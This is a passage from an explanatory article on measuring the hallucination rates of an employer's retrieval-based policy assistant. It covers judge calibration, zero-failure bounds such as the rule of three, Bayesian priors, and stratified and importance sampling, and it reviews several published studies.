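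Suppose the employer installs a new version of the policy assistant with the same true hallucination rate, 1.3%, as the old one. The new version writes longer answers, and the judge's specificity falls from 0.995 to 0.99. The judge now flags 2.0% of the answers. With the old calibration, the corrected rate is also 2.0%, so the new version appears to hallucinate about 50% more than the old one, even though the true rate is the same.

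Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found much larger errors on real data. Two judges graded answers from the models Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 to questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. On biology, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw labels from one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Applying Rogan–Gladen with one calibration for both models made the error worse, putting Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49 that excluded the true difference.

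The judge was bad at grading Gemma's biology answers. Fiedler measures a judge's quality by Youden's *J*, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. A *J* of 0 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *J* was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Because the correction divides by *J*, a small *J* magnifies every error in the calibration. Calibrating separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the Rogan–Gladen interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ with separate calibration correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the lead at about 15 points.

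Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each system with a confidence interval, along with the difference in *J* between systems. These checks can reveal a problem but cannot rule one out. On the mathematics questions, the differences in *J* were not statistically significant, yet the shared calibration produced a clear advantage for Qwen even though the two models were practically tied.

A high *J* is also not enough when hallucinations are rare. The judge with a specificity of 0.98 has a *J* of 0.73, far above the values in the biology test, but its corrected rate was still negative. The employer should therefore check the false-alarm rate as well as *J*. It should also recalibrate with answers from the new version whenever the assistant changes.

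### When the judge flags nothing

When the judge flags nothing, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives zero if the judge's specificity is perfect and a negative number otherwise, whatever its sensitivity. The result therefore doesn't show whether the assistant is flawless or the judge never flags anything. Zhang and colleagues conclude that, without independent human labels, a zero from a gate like their ordering agent's sets no limit on the true defect rate.

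Zero flags do become informative once the evaluator has evidence of the judge's sensitivity. No flags in 2,000 answers puts the flagged rate below about 0.15% with 95% confidence, by a rule explained in the next section. The true rate can be at most that figure divided by the sensitivity:

- With a sensitivity of 0.75, the upper bound is 0.2%.
- With a sensitivity of 0.20, it is 0.75%.
- With no evidence about sensitivity, there is no useful bound, because the sensitivity could be close to zero.

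If the judge caught 8 of 10 hallucinated answers that people had found independently, its sensitivity could be as low as 49% (a one-sided 95% limit). At that sensitivity, the upper bound on the hallucination rate rises to 0.3%. Since either limit could be wrong, the combined confidence is only guaranteed to be at least 90%.

### Auditing the answers the judge passed

The most direct remedy is to have people check some of the answers that the judge did not flag. Suppose the judge flags 150 of 10,000 answers. People check all 150 and confirm that 60 are hallucinated. They then check a random 1,000 of the 9,850 unflagged answers and find no hallucinations.

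The 9,850 unflagged answers could still include a few hallucinated ones. If they included 28, a random sample of 1,000 would miss all of them about 5% of the time, so with 95% confidence they include no more than about 28. With the 60 already confirmed, the whole batch contains between 60 and about 90 hallucinated answers, a rate of 0.6% to 0.9%. If the audit had found one hallucinated answer, the best estimate for the batch would be about 70 and the upper limit about 105.

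This method doesn't need a separate estimate of specificity, because people remove the false alarms. It also works if the judge's sensitivity has changed since the last test, because the audit checks the current batch for misses. With the same 150 flags, the Rogan–Gladen correction would depend heavily on the estimated specificity. An estimate of 0.985 would give a rate of zero, despite the 60 confirmed cases.

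Checking 1,150 answers takes each human grader 115 hours at six minutes an answer. Using the judge gives a more precise estimate for the same hours. Without it, a random sample of 1,150 answers would contain about seven hallucinated ones at a rate of 0.6%, and the 95% interval would be 0.3% to 1.3%, or roughly 30 to 125 per 10,000. This advantage depends on the judge catching most of the hallucinated answers. If it caught few, the audit would probably find several misses, which would raise the upper limit.

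The range of 60 to 90 applies only to this batch. Another 10,000 questions from the same year could easily produce 50 or 70 confirmed cases, so an annual rate needs a wider interval that includes this sampling error.

The range also assumes that the human graders are right. If they overlook one hallucinated answer in five, there would be about 75 hallucinated answers among the flagged ones, rather than the 60 confirmed, and up to about 35 among the unflagged ones. The upper end of the range would then be about 110 instead of 90. Graders may be more likely to overlook an error if they know the judge passed the answer, so the evaluator should mix the 150 flagged answers with the 1,000 unflagged ones and hide the judge's labels.

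## Why a test with no failures does not show a zero rate

Suppose the evaluator draws 500 questions at random from the policy assistant's log, and careful graders check every answer and find no unsupported claims. This result does not show that the assistant meets the manager's target of zero hallucinations, because an assistant that gives 1,000 hallucinated answers a year would get the same result about 61% of the time.

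### The chance of passing by luck

Let *p* be the assistant's true hallucination rate. Each randomly drawn question gets a good answer with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* independent questions all get good answers is

P(no failures) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a system's hallucination rate is 0.1%, the probability that it answers 500 questions without a failure is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 0.61. Adding questions lowers this probability but never brings it to zero, because the product of positive numbers is always positive. A test with no failures is therefore possible at every rate below 100%, and no finite number of questions can rule out every rate above zero.

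| True rate | Hallucinated answers a year | Chance of passing 500 questions | 3,000 questions | 30,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.7% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 61% | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 95% | 74% | 5% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 99.5% | 97% | 74% |

A perfect assistant would pass every time. With 500 questions, the assistants in the last two rows are almost indistinguishable from it.

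Limiting the claim to last year's million answers, without including future ones, makes a zero rate hardly any easier to show. If exactly one of the million is hallucinated, a random sample of 500 misses it 99.95% of the time. Reviewers would have to check 950,000 answers to have a 95% chance of finding it.

### The rule of three

A clean test does exclude high rates. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean test would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

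(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3 and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. For 500 clean answers, it gives an upper bound of 3/500, or 0.6%, which would be 6,000 hallucinated answers a year.

| Questions, all answered without hallucination | 95% upper bound | Hallucinated answers a year at that rate | Hours for each human grader |
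|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 | 10 |
| 299 | 1% | 10,000 | 30 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 6,000 | 50 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 300 |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 100 | 3,000 |
| 299,572 | 0.001% | 10 | 30,000 |

Reducing the bound tenfold takes ten times as many questions. At six minutes an answer, grading the questions in the last row would take each grader about 17 years of full-time work. If the manager wants 99% confidence, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.6, and a bound of 0.1% needs 4,603 questions answered without a failure.

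The bound of 0.6% means that if the true rate were higher, fewer than 5% of such tests would have no failures. It does not mean the rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.6%, because that probability would also depend on what the evaluator believed before the test. The bound is one-sided, whereas the intervals given earlier for tests with failures allow a 2.5% error on each side. A two-sided calculation with the same data gives an upper limit of about 0.7%, so the evaluator should state which kind of bound they used.

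The manager might want a year without a hallucinated answer. To have a 95% chance of that, the assistant would need a hallucination rate of about 1 in 20 million. Showing that the rate is this low takes about 58 million answers without a hallucination, or 58 years of the employer's traffic.

### What the bound takes for granted

The rule of three applies only to the kind of questions in the test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) points out that a clean result on one mix of inputs puts no limit on the failure rate for a different mix, unless there is reason to think the two rates are related. If the evaluator tested only single-fact questions, the assistant could pass and still get every superseded-version question wrong, which would mean 70,000 wrong answers a year.

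The held-back test has the same problem in a milder form, because single-fact questions make up 55% of the traffic but only 150 of the test's 500 questions. With no failures in those 150, the failure rate on single-fact questions could still be 2%, which alone would add 1.1 percentage points to the overall rate. The upper bound for a held-back test with no failures is therefore about 1.1%, nearly twice the bound from 500 questions drawn at random.

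Related questions also make a lucky pass more likely. In the earlier design with 12 questions on each of 50 policies, if the assistant always gets either all 12 right or all 12 wrong, the test has only 50 independent chances to find a failure. If it finds none, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 6%. Applying the rule of three to all 600 questions would wrongly give 0.5%.

As with an automated judge, the evaluator has to divide the bound by the graders' sensitivity. If the graders catch 80% of hallucinations, the bound for 500 random questions rises from 0.6% to 0.75%.

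### A published claim of 100%

Wood and Forbes (2024), in *100% Elimination of Hallucinations on RAGTruth for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo*, reported a perfect score for Acurai, their company's product. Acurai rewrites the question and the retrieved passages before the language model sees them. It is based on the idea that models confuse similar terms, so it splits a question about the chemical and physical properties of calcium and magnesium into four questions. It then turns the passages into short statements and pairs each question with only the statements that belong to it.

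Wood and Forbes tested Acurai on RAGTruth questions for which annotators had marked an answer by GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 Turbo as conflicting with the passages. They ran the same questions and passages through Acurai, using the same models, and compared the new answers with the passages. They found no hallucinations in the 37 answers.

The Acurai paper reports a 95% confidence interval of 91% to 100% for the success rate and concludes that Acurai should eliminate that share of hallucinations "in the general population under the same conditions". By that calculation, the method could fail on as many as one in eleven similar questions.

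The result is also not a hallucination rate, because the test used only questions that the model had already got wrong. Suppose the policy assistant hallucinates on 2% of questions, or 20,000 a year, and a tool like this repairs 91% of those answers, leaving 1,800 hallucinations. If the rewriting also introduces hallucinations into 0.5% of the answers that were good, it adds another 4,900. The 37 questions could not reveal these new errors, because none of them had a good original answer.

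The selection also left out RAGTruth's other category, "baseless" additions, which would include an invented deadline of 31 March. The title's "100%" therefore covers 37 conflicts, not all the hallucinations RAGTruth records for the two models.

A model's answers vary from one run to the next, so some of the 37 answers might have been free of hallucinations on a second attempt without Acurai. The paper describes no such rerun. However, this variation is unlikely to explain the whole result. Even if the unmodified models gave hallucination-free answers 90% of the time, they would give 37 in a row only about 2% of the time.

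The grading is a bigger concern, because Wood and Forbes graded their own product's answers. They set aside the annotators' notes, with some justification. For example, an annotator had marked "late 18th century" as conflicting with "late 1700s". They also published all the answers so others could check them.

The result can depend on how strict the grader is, as one answer printed in the paper shows. The source passage reports that "it has been said" that holding an ice cube to the neck has various benefits, and lists fewer thyroid problems as a potential benefit. Acurai's answer states that "it's been found to help reduce symptoms associated with thyroid issues". Wood and Forbes recorded no error, but a strict grader could call this unsupported because the passage mentions no finding. Changing that label would give 36 successes in 37 and an interval of 86% to 99.5%.

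The study is reasonable evidence that the rewriting fixes most conflicts of this kind when the model receives the right text. Wood and Forbes acknowledge that each question came with only three passages, nearly all relevant, and that they tested only one family of models. The policy assistant has to find the passages itself among 400 documents, and the 2023 leave policy is still in the folder.

### How far a clean result should change a belief

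Suppose a supplier says that an update has halved the hallucination rate from 0.1% to 0.05%, and the employer thinks the two rates are equally likely. Kaur's paper calculates how much a clean test should change such a belief. The calculation uses the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of the result at the higher rate divided by its chance at the lower rate. With 520 questions, the size of a widely used set of harmful requests called AdvBench, it is

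(0.999 / 0.9995)⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.77

Multiplying the even odds by 0.77 lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 44%. The employer has learned very little, because both versions of the assistant would probably have passed.

The same clean result is much more informative when failures are common. If the rate is either 1% or 0.5%, the ratio is about 0.07, and the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 7%. When one rate is half the other, shifting the odds tenfold towards the lower rate takes 458 questions without a failure if the higher rate is 1%, 4,602 if it is 0.1% and 46,049 if it is 0.01%.

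A single failure in 520 questions would shift the odds between 0.1% and 0.05% by a factor of 1.54 toward 0.1%, which is slightly stronger evidence than no failures. If the higher rate is above about 0.13% and the lower is still half of it, a clean result on a test of this size is stronger evidence than a single failure. Kaur uses this to argue against dismissing clean tests altogether. Of the eight public safety test sets in the paper, seven are large enough to bound a failure rate at 1% with 95% confidence, but none is large enough to bound it at 0.1%.

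### The same problem in aircraft software

Engineers had reached the same limit with flight-control software, where some systems have to fail less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

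Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test such software. They started from the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which gives the chance of at least one failure in *n* inputs when each input has a chance *p* of failure. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight runs for about 10 billion hours, on average, before it fails. The first failure would take more than a million years to appear in a test of one copy, or about 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

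Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly and that engineers can test much faster than real time. If a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to 16 days. The policy assistant partly fits this description, because software could split 300,000 questions among many copies of it and might have the answers within days. But Butler and Finelli add that deciding whether an output is correct often takes longer than producing it, and grading the assistant's answers would still take 30,000 hours.

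Automating the grading creates a different problem. In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe that fast, cheap computers have made very long tests feasible. The main doubt is therefore now about other parts of the test, such as whether the program that checks the outputs can be trusted. For the policy assistant, that program is the automated judge.

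In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini also asked how long software is likely to keep working after a period without failures. For an observer who starts with no information, there is an even chance that the software will run for another period of the same length without failing. An observer who can test for only a thousand hours, but wants to expect a million without failure, must believe before the test that the software will run for close to a million.

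A supplier's good record on earlier projects gives limited assurance about the next one. Suppose a supplier has installed ten similar assistants and all ten met their targets. For someone with no other information, the chance that the next one will miss its target is 1/12, or about 8%, even if the new installation is comparable to the others.

In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that their basic message still held, but objected to readers inferring a fixed numerical limit from it. What testing can show depends on the system, the budget and the other evidence available.

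### Starting from a belief in zero

The rule of three uses only the test result. A Bayesian analysis also uses a prior, the probabilities that the evaluator assigns to the possible rates before the test. The evaluator can then calculate the probability that the rate is exactly zero, which can be very high after enough answers without a hallucination.

The probability that the true rate is zero after a clean test depends on the prior. *From Hume to Jaynes* (Costa, 2025) illustrates this with the old problem of whether the sun will always rise, and the same mathematics applies to the assistant. Suppose the evaluator starts with a uniform prior, which treats every rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely. After *n* clean answers, the probability that the next answer is also clean is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), or 99.8% for 500. But the probability that the rate is exactly zero remains zero however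 long the test runs, because a uniform prior gives no weight to any single point.

This prior is also pessimistic about long runs. After *n* clean answers, the chance that the next *m* are all clean is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). After 500 clean answers, that chance is about 50% for the next 500 answers and 0.05% for a full year of one million answers.

The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a way around this in the 1930s. The evaluator assigns half of the prior probability to a rate of exactly zero and spreads the other half evenly over all other rates. After *n* answers without a hallucination, the probability of a zero rate is then (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With 500 such answers, the evaluator could report a 99.8% probability that the assistant never hallucinates.

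That figure comes largely from the second half of the prior, which is spread evenly. That half gives as much weight to rates between 40% and 41% as to rates between 0 and 1%, and a few dozen clean answers eliminate most of its weight. A more realistic alternative to a perfect assistant is one that hallucinates rarely. The table shows the probability of a zero rate after the same 500 clean answers, starting from 50% each time.

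| What the rate would be if it is not zero | Probability of a zero rate after 500 clean answers |
|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 100%, equally likely | 99.8% |
| 0.1% | 62% |
| 0.01% | 51% |

Costa objects that the prior probability given to a rate of exactly zero is arbitrary and cannot be inferred from the data. A sceptic who gave it 1% instead of 50%, and spread the rest evenly over the other possible rates, would reach about 83% after 500 clean answers, while someone who gave it 0% would stay at 0%.

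An assessor sometimes has good reason to give some probability to a failure rate of exactly zero. *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2015) considers programs so simple that their designers may have made no mistakes. The assessor gives the probability that the program is perfect and the probability that its failure rate is above zero but below some chosen level, rather than a complete prior. Zhao and colleagues then look for the prior that fits both probabilities and gives the lowest final probability of perfection.

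For example, an assessor might assign a 50% probability to a hallucination rate of zero, 45% to rates above zero but below 0.1%, and 5% to higher rates. In the worst case, the whole 45% belongs to rates so close to zero that no practical test could detect them. Answers without hallucinations then reduce only the probability of the higher rates. Even after an unlimited number of such answers, the guaranteed probability of a zero rate is no higher than 0.50/0.95, or about 53%.

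Zhao and colleagues concede that this result is too conservative to be of much practical use. They get higher figures by ruling out priors that an assessor would find unreasonable, but the assessor has to do this before seeing the test results. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) continues in this direction. In one of its examples, confidence does grow with failure-free operation, but the assessor starts out 90% sure that the software has no faults.

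A strong prior belief that the rate is zero needs a justification in the system's design, such as a restriction on what the system can output. The policy assistant seems to have no such justification, because its language model can write almost any sentence and the folder contains an outdated policy.

### Systems that people can check completely

The argument from sampling doesn't apply if people can check every possible answer. Suppose the employer replaces the assistant with a list of 300 common questions, each with a stored answer. The software matches an employee's question to one on the list and displays its answer, or displays a message that there is no match. At six minutes each, a specialist can check all 300 answers in 30 hours. If the check is accurate, none of the stored answers contains an unsupported claim, and the employer doesn't need a confidence interval.

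This works only if the answers are stored. If a language model writes a new answer each time, one checked answer to each of the 300 questions is again only a sample of what it might write. The specialist also has to repeat the check whenever a policy changes.

Checking every stored answer does not show whether the system matches each question to the right one. An employee who has just returned from parental leave might ask about carry-over and get "five days", the stored answer for everyone else. This counts as a hallucination because it is wrong for this employee. Employees can phrase questions in endless ways, so nobody can check every possible match. The evaluator has to estimate the rate of wrong matches from a sample, and the rule of three applies again if the sample contains no wrong matches.

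A system that only quotes offers a different guarantee, because its design prevents it from displaying an invented quotation. The language model may choose a passage, but a simple program displays it only if the text occurs word for word in a current policy. Otherwise, the employee sees a refusal. The guarantee holds whatever the language model does and for every question, including those that nobody has thought of.

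The system can still quote the wrong passage. It might answer a question about carrying over leave with a paragraph about holiday pay, or quote the five-day limit to someone covered by the exception. If the 2023 policy is on the list of permitted sources by mistake, "ten days" will pass the check. Short extracts can also mislead. For example, "may carry over all unused leave" is an exact quotation from a sentence that begins "Staff returning from parental leave". Showing whole paragraphs reduces this risk but makes replies longer.

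Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper describes two limits of proofs about software. A proof can contain a mistake, although they expected better techniques to make this much less of a problem. More fundamentally, a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, and the real system may differ from that description. A proof about the quotation program would assume that the program's copy of the policies is current and that the screen shows the whole passage. The proof would not establish either assumption, but the employer can check both.

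A quotation system may be a good choice for the manager. It replaces the open-ended risk of invented rules with some irrelevant or incomplete quotations, which employees can sometimes spot themselves. But it loses much of what people like about the assistant, such as combining the travel and remote-working policies into one direct answer.

### Theorems about inevitable hallucination

A finite test with no failures does not show that a system's hallucination rate is zero, even if the system never hallucinates. This limit does not depend on the theorems that several researchers have used to argue that language models must hallucinate.

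The best-known recent results come from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They compare writing a correct statement with the apparently easier task of judging whether a given statement is correct. A language model assigns a probability to every statement, so one can turn it into a judge by accepting the statements whose probability is above a threshold. In its simplest form, their theorem is

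error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid statements / number of erroneous statements) − δ

The misclassification rate is how often this judge is wrong on an equal mix of valid and erroneous statements. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the difference between the share of training text and the share of the model's own output that the judge accepts. If valid and erroneous statements are hard to tell apart and the last two terms are small, the model must produce errors.

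The theorem is mainly informative about base models, which have had only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to match its training text. The standard objective at this stage, cross-entropy, tends to make δ small, because if δ were large, a simple rescaling of the probabilities would improve the model's score. Kalai and colleagues also assume that the training text contains no errors. This assumption favors the model, since real training text contains errors that the model may repeat.

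A more specific result applies to arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which follow no pattern a model could use to infer one from the others. For these facts, a base model's error rate is at least roughly the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts correction terms. Assuming perfect calibration, these lower the 20% by about one percentage point with a billion training examples and by about 12 with a million.

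Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that every language model must hallucinate. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that only repeats text from an error-free collection. They also describe a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise replies "I don't know". They prove that a language model that makes no errors must be poorly calibrated, but later stages of training often make models less calibrated anyway.

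Earlier theorems show a trade-off between accuracy and breadth. For many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or be unable to produce some valid ones. A system that only quotes is unable to produce some valid statements.

None of this gives a minimum hallucination rate for the policy assistant. The theorem about arbitrary facts covers what a model can recall from training, but the assistant receives the leave policy along with the question. The assumption about calibration also does not cover the later stages of training that the assistant's language model has been through.

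Another argument from Kalai and colleagues does apply to retrieval systems. Most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses when it is unsure scores higher than one that abstains. They point out that this scoring still rewards guessing when a search fails to produce a confident answer. For example, a user might ask the policy assistant for the deadline for using carried-over leave, and the search might return a relevant policy that gives no date.

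## Test designs for very low hallucination rates

With a plain random sample, an evaluator needs about 3,000 answers with no hallucinations to show that the hallucination rate is below 0.1%. Most of the grading time goes to questions that the assistant almost always gets right. The evaluator can learn more from each graded answer by sampling hard questions more often, stopping as soon as the result is clear, or deliberately searching for failures. Each of these designs needs extra assumptions, and some do not estimate the hallucination rate.

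### Oversampling the hard questions

Suppose the evaluator can identify a group of hard questions that makes up 5% of the policy assistant's traffic, and the assistant hallucinates on 2% of these questions and on 0.01% of the rest. The overall rate is 0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 0.01%, or about 0.11%. That is roughly 1,100 hallucinated answers a year, of which 1,000 come from the hard questions.

A proportional sample of 1,000 questions includes only 50 hard ones and yields about one hallucinated answer. Splitting the sample equally between hard and easier questions gives 500 hard ones and about ten hallucinated answers. The evaluator then weights each group's hallucination rate by the group's share of real traffic, so the oversampling does not bias the estimate.

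| Hard and easy questions | Variance from hard questions | Variance from easy questions | Standard error of the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 950 (proportional) | 0.98 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.09 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.10 points |
| 500 and 500 (equal) | 0.10 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.18 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.05 points |
| 424 and 576 (lowest variance) | 0.12 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.16 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.05 points |

The equal split cuts the variance by a factor of 3.9, so its 1,000 questions give about as precise an estimate as 3,900 drawn at random. The last row is the Neyman allocation, which Jerzy Neyman described in 1934. It sets each group's sample size in proportion to the group's traffic share multiplied by its standard deviation, √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Here it is only 2% better than the equal split.

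Neyman's formula requires the failure rates that the test is supposed to measure. A pilot of 50 easy questions would almost certainly find no failures, and the formula would then assign no further questions to the easy group, which makes up 95% of the traffic. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) found that allocations based directly on small pilots could increase the squared error more than tenfold. Its method draws a plausible variance for each group at random before choosing the next question, so a group with little data still gets some questions. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites an earlier finding that a small pilot can make Neyman allocation worse than an equal split. An employer with little failure data should probably use the equal split.

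The fourfold gain also depends on a 200-fold difference between the two failure rates. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) reports that, on an ordinary knowledge benchmark, equal and proportional allocation each reduced the squared error by only about 9% compared with plain random sampling. An approximation to Neyman's formula reduced it by about 16%.

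### What the easy questions can hide

The most likely result of the equal split is ten hallucinated answers to hard questions and none to easy ones. The weighted estimate is then 0.10%, with a calculated standard error of only 0.03 percentage points, because the easy group, with no failures, adds no variance. But by the rule of three, 500 easy answers with no hallucinations are compatible with a rate of up to 0.6%. Easy questions make up 95% of the traffic, so they alone could add up to 0.57 percentage points to the overall rate, or 5,700 hallucinated answers a year.

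The proportional sample has 950 easy questions, and if none produces a hallucination, their contribution is at most 0.30 points. The design with the smaller variance therefore gives the weaker guarantee. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives a general version of this conflict. Neyman allocation minimises the variance, while proportional allocation minimises the width of a Hoeffding bound, which holds for any failure rates in the groups. In this example, the equal split makes the Hoeffding bound about 35% wider.

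To show that easy questions contribute at most 0.01 percentage points to the overall hallucination rate, the evaluator would need about 28,500 answers to easy questions, all free of hallucinations. Oversampling is therefore a good way to estimate a rate when most failures occur where the evaluator expects them, but it cannot confirm that expectation.

### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, every question can have its own chance of selection. Let *P*(*z*) be the share of traffic that consists of question *z*, and let *f*(*z*) be 1 if the assistant hallucinates on it and 0 otherwise. The hallucination rate is the sum of *P*(*z*)*f*(*z*) over all questions. If the evaluator draws questions with different probabilities *Q*(*z*), multiplying and dividing by *Q*(*z*) leaves the rate unchanged:

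rate = Σ *P*(*z*) *f*(*z*) = Σ *Q*(*z*) × [*f*(*z*) *P*(*z*) / *Q*(*z*)]

The last expression is the average of the bracketed quantity over questions drawn from *Q*. The evaluator can therefore estimate the rate by weighting each failure by *P*/*Q*, adding up the weights, and dividing by the number of questions drawn. The estimate is unbiased as long as *Q* is above zero for every question the system could fail.

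With an equal split between hard and easy questions, each hard failure has a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, so ten of them in 1,000 questions give an estimate of 0.10%. Each easy failure has a weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, so a single one would raise the estimate to 0.29%.

In theory, the best *Q* selects only questions that fail, in proportion to their traffic. Every draw then contributes the same amount to the estimate, so the variance is zero. But choosing this *Q* requires already knowing which questions fail, which would make the test unnecessary. In practice, the evaluator learns an approximate *Q* from earlier failures, and this *Q* may give a very low probability to some other questions that also fail. A common precaution, called defensive sampling, is to draw a fixed share of the questions from ordinary traffic. If that share is 10%, no failure can have a weight above 10.

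This precaution limits the weights, but the test can still miss some kinds of failure. Of 1,000 questions, only about 100 would come from ordinary traffic. If an unexpected kind of failure affects 0.1% of traffic and the learned *Q* never selects it, the test will miss it about 90% of the time. The estimate will then be too low, and its interval may still be narrow.

### The five-nines study

"Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or ten failures in a million. Estimating a failure rate that low to within about 10% takes roughly ten million random questions. Kim, Gu and colleagues used importance sampling to reduce this number for arithmetic problems (*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, ICML 2026).

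The test problems came from nine templates based on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each template is a short story with slots for names and numbers, and filling the slots gave about 100,000 problems per template. The three models tested were Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b with low reasoning effort and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each model answered a problem several times, and its majority answer counted.

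The failures clustered heavily around particular numbers. On one template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. On another, 81% of Gemini's involved the number 35, and it repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong. On a third, which gives a ratio of teaspoons of sugar to cups of water, 86% of Qwen's failures came from problems where the number for water was 1. Qwen tended to convert the cup into teaspoons instead of using the ratio.

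The researchers used the cross-entropy method to find such patterns automatically:

1. Give every value in every slot the same chance of selection.
2. Draw a batch of problems and keep the ones the model fails.
3. Calculate how often each value appears among the failures, weighting each failure by *P*/*Q*.
4. Move the selection chances a tenth of the way towards those frequencies.
5. Repeat for ten rounds, then mix in some uniformly drawn problems and estimate the failure rate by importance sampling.

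For Gemini on one template, this gave an interval of the same width as uniform sampling with 156 times fewer model runs. For every other pairing of model and template, the gain ranged from nothing to about 17-fold, and most gains were above twofold. The 156-fold gain also depended on taking the majority of 16 answers. With a majority of four, the gain on the same template was only about 1.1-fold, because voting removes occasional slips and leaves the mistakes that recur.

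The gains are also somewhat idealised. Kim and colleagues resampled stored answers, 16 to 40 per problem, instead of running the models again. They compared only settings whose 99% intervals contained the true rate about 99% of the time, which they could check because they already knew that rate almost exactly. An employer would have to choose the settings without knowing it.

Despite its title, the paper highlights failure rates between 0.01% and 0.1%, at least ten times the five-nines target. On one template, for example, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.025% of problems and Qwen on 0.061%. The result is still useful because an ordinary benchmark would show both models as nearly perfect. Where a model had no failures, the method had no data to work with, so the paper gives the ordinary binomial upper bound, which is 0.00053% for a million problems.

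### Whether policy questions would cluster too

The policy assistant's mistakes probably cluster to some extent. The outdated leave policy can cause the same mistake in thousands of conversations, much as problems with the fraction 2/7 accounted for most of gpt-oss-20b's failures on one template. But staff questions don't come from a template with slots to fill, so the evaluator cannot make one value more likely and generate more questions containing it.

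The evaluator could replace the slots with features of each logged question, such as the policy it concerns, whether that policy has an older version and whether the employee mentions special circumstances. These features would miss any cause of failure that nobody had thought to record.

A more flexible approach treats the log as a fixed pool and gives each question a selection probability based on a risk score. *CELEUS* (2026) uses a method of this kind that requires no slots or templates. A second model predicts the result for every question in the pool, and each graded answer corrects the total of those predictions, with a weight that depends on the question's selection probability. The method reached a target precision with 54–62% fewer graded answers than the methods it was compared with.

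For the policy assistant, an automated judge could supply the score. A bad score would make the test less efficient but would not bias the estimate, as long as people grade the selected answers and every question has a known, non-zero chance of selection. The earlier audit of flagged and unflagged answers is a simple version of this design.

The resulting estimate applies to the questions in the log. To extend it to future questions, *CELEUS* adds a margin based on the size of the pool. Even with a million questions in the pool, this margin is about 0.15 percentage points if half of the 5% error allowance goes to it. That is more than the 0.11% rate in the example, so the extended estimate is of little use for claims about very low future rates.

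The assistant also answers each question once, without a majority vote. A vote would remove an invented deadline that appears in one run out of five, but without one, some employees would receive it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method may work less well on single answers. Their smallest setting needed 5,000 problems for the ten learning rounds. A program graded those problems, whereas people would need 500 hours to grade as many policy answers. A gain of two to four times therefore seems more realistic for this employer than one of 156 times, but nobody appears to have measured it.

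### Stopping early without spoiling the error rate

Checking results repeatedly during a test can multiply the error rate of ordinary statistical methods. In one simulation, *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) compared six equally good models and checked the ranking 200 times during the test. Ordinary methods with a nominal error rate of 5% reported a false difference in 30% to 51% of runs, while a method designed for repeated checking did so in 1.6%.

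Such a test can work like a bet. Suppose the manager will accept the assistant if its hallucination rate is below 1%, and the evaluator hopes the rate is about 0.2%. The evaluator starts with a score of 1 and draws questions at random from the log:

- After each good answer, multiply the score by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008.
- After each hallucinated answer, multiply it by 0.002/0.01, or 0.2.
- Accept the assistant if the score reaches 20.

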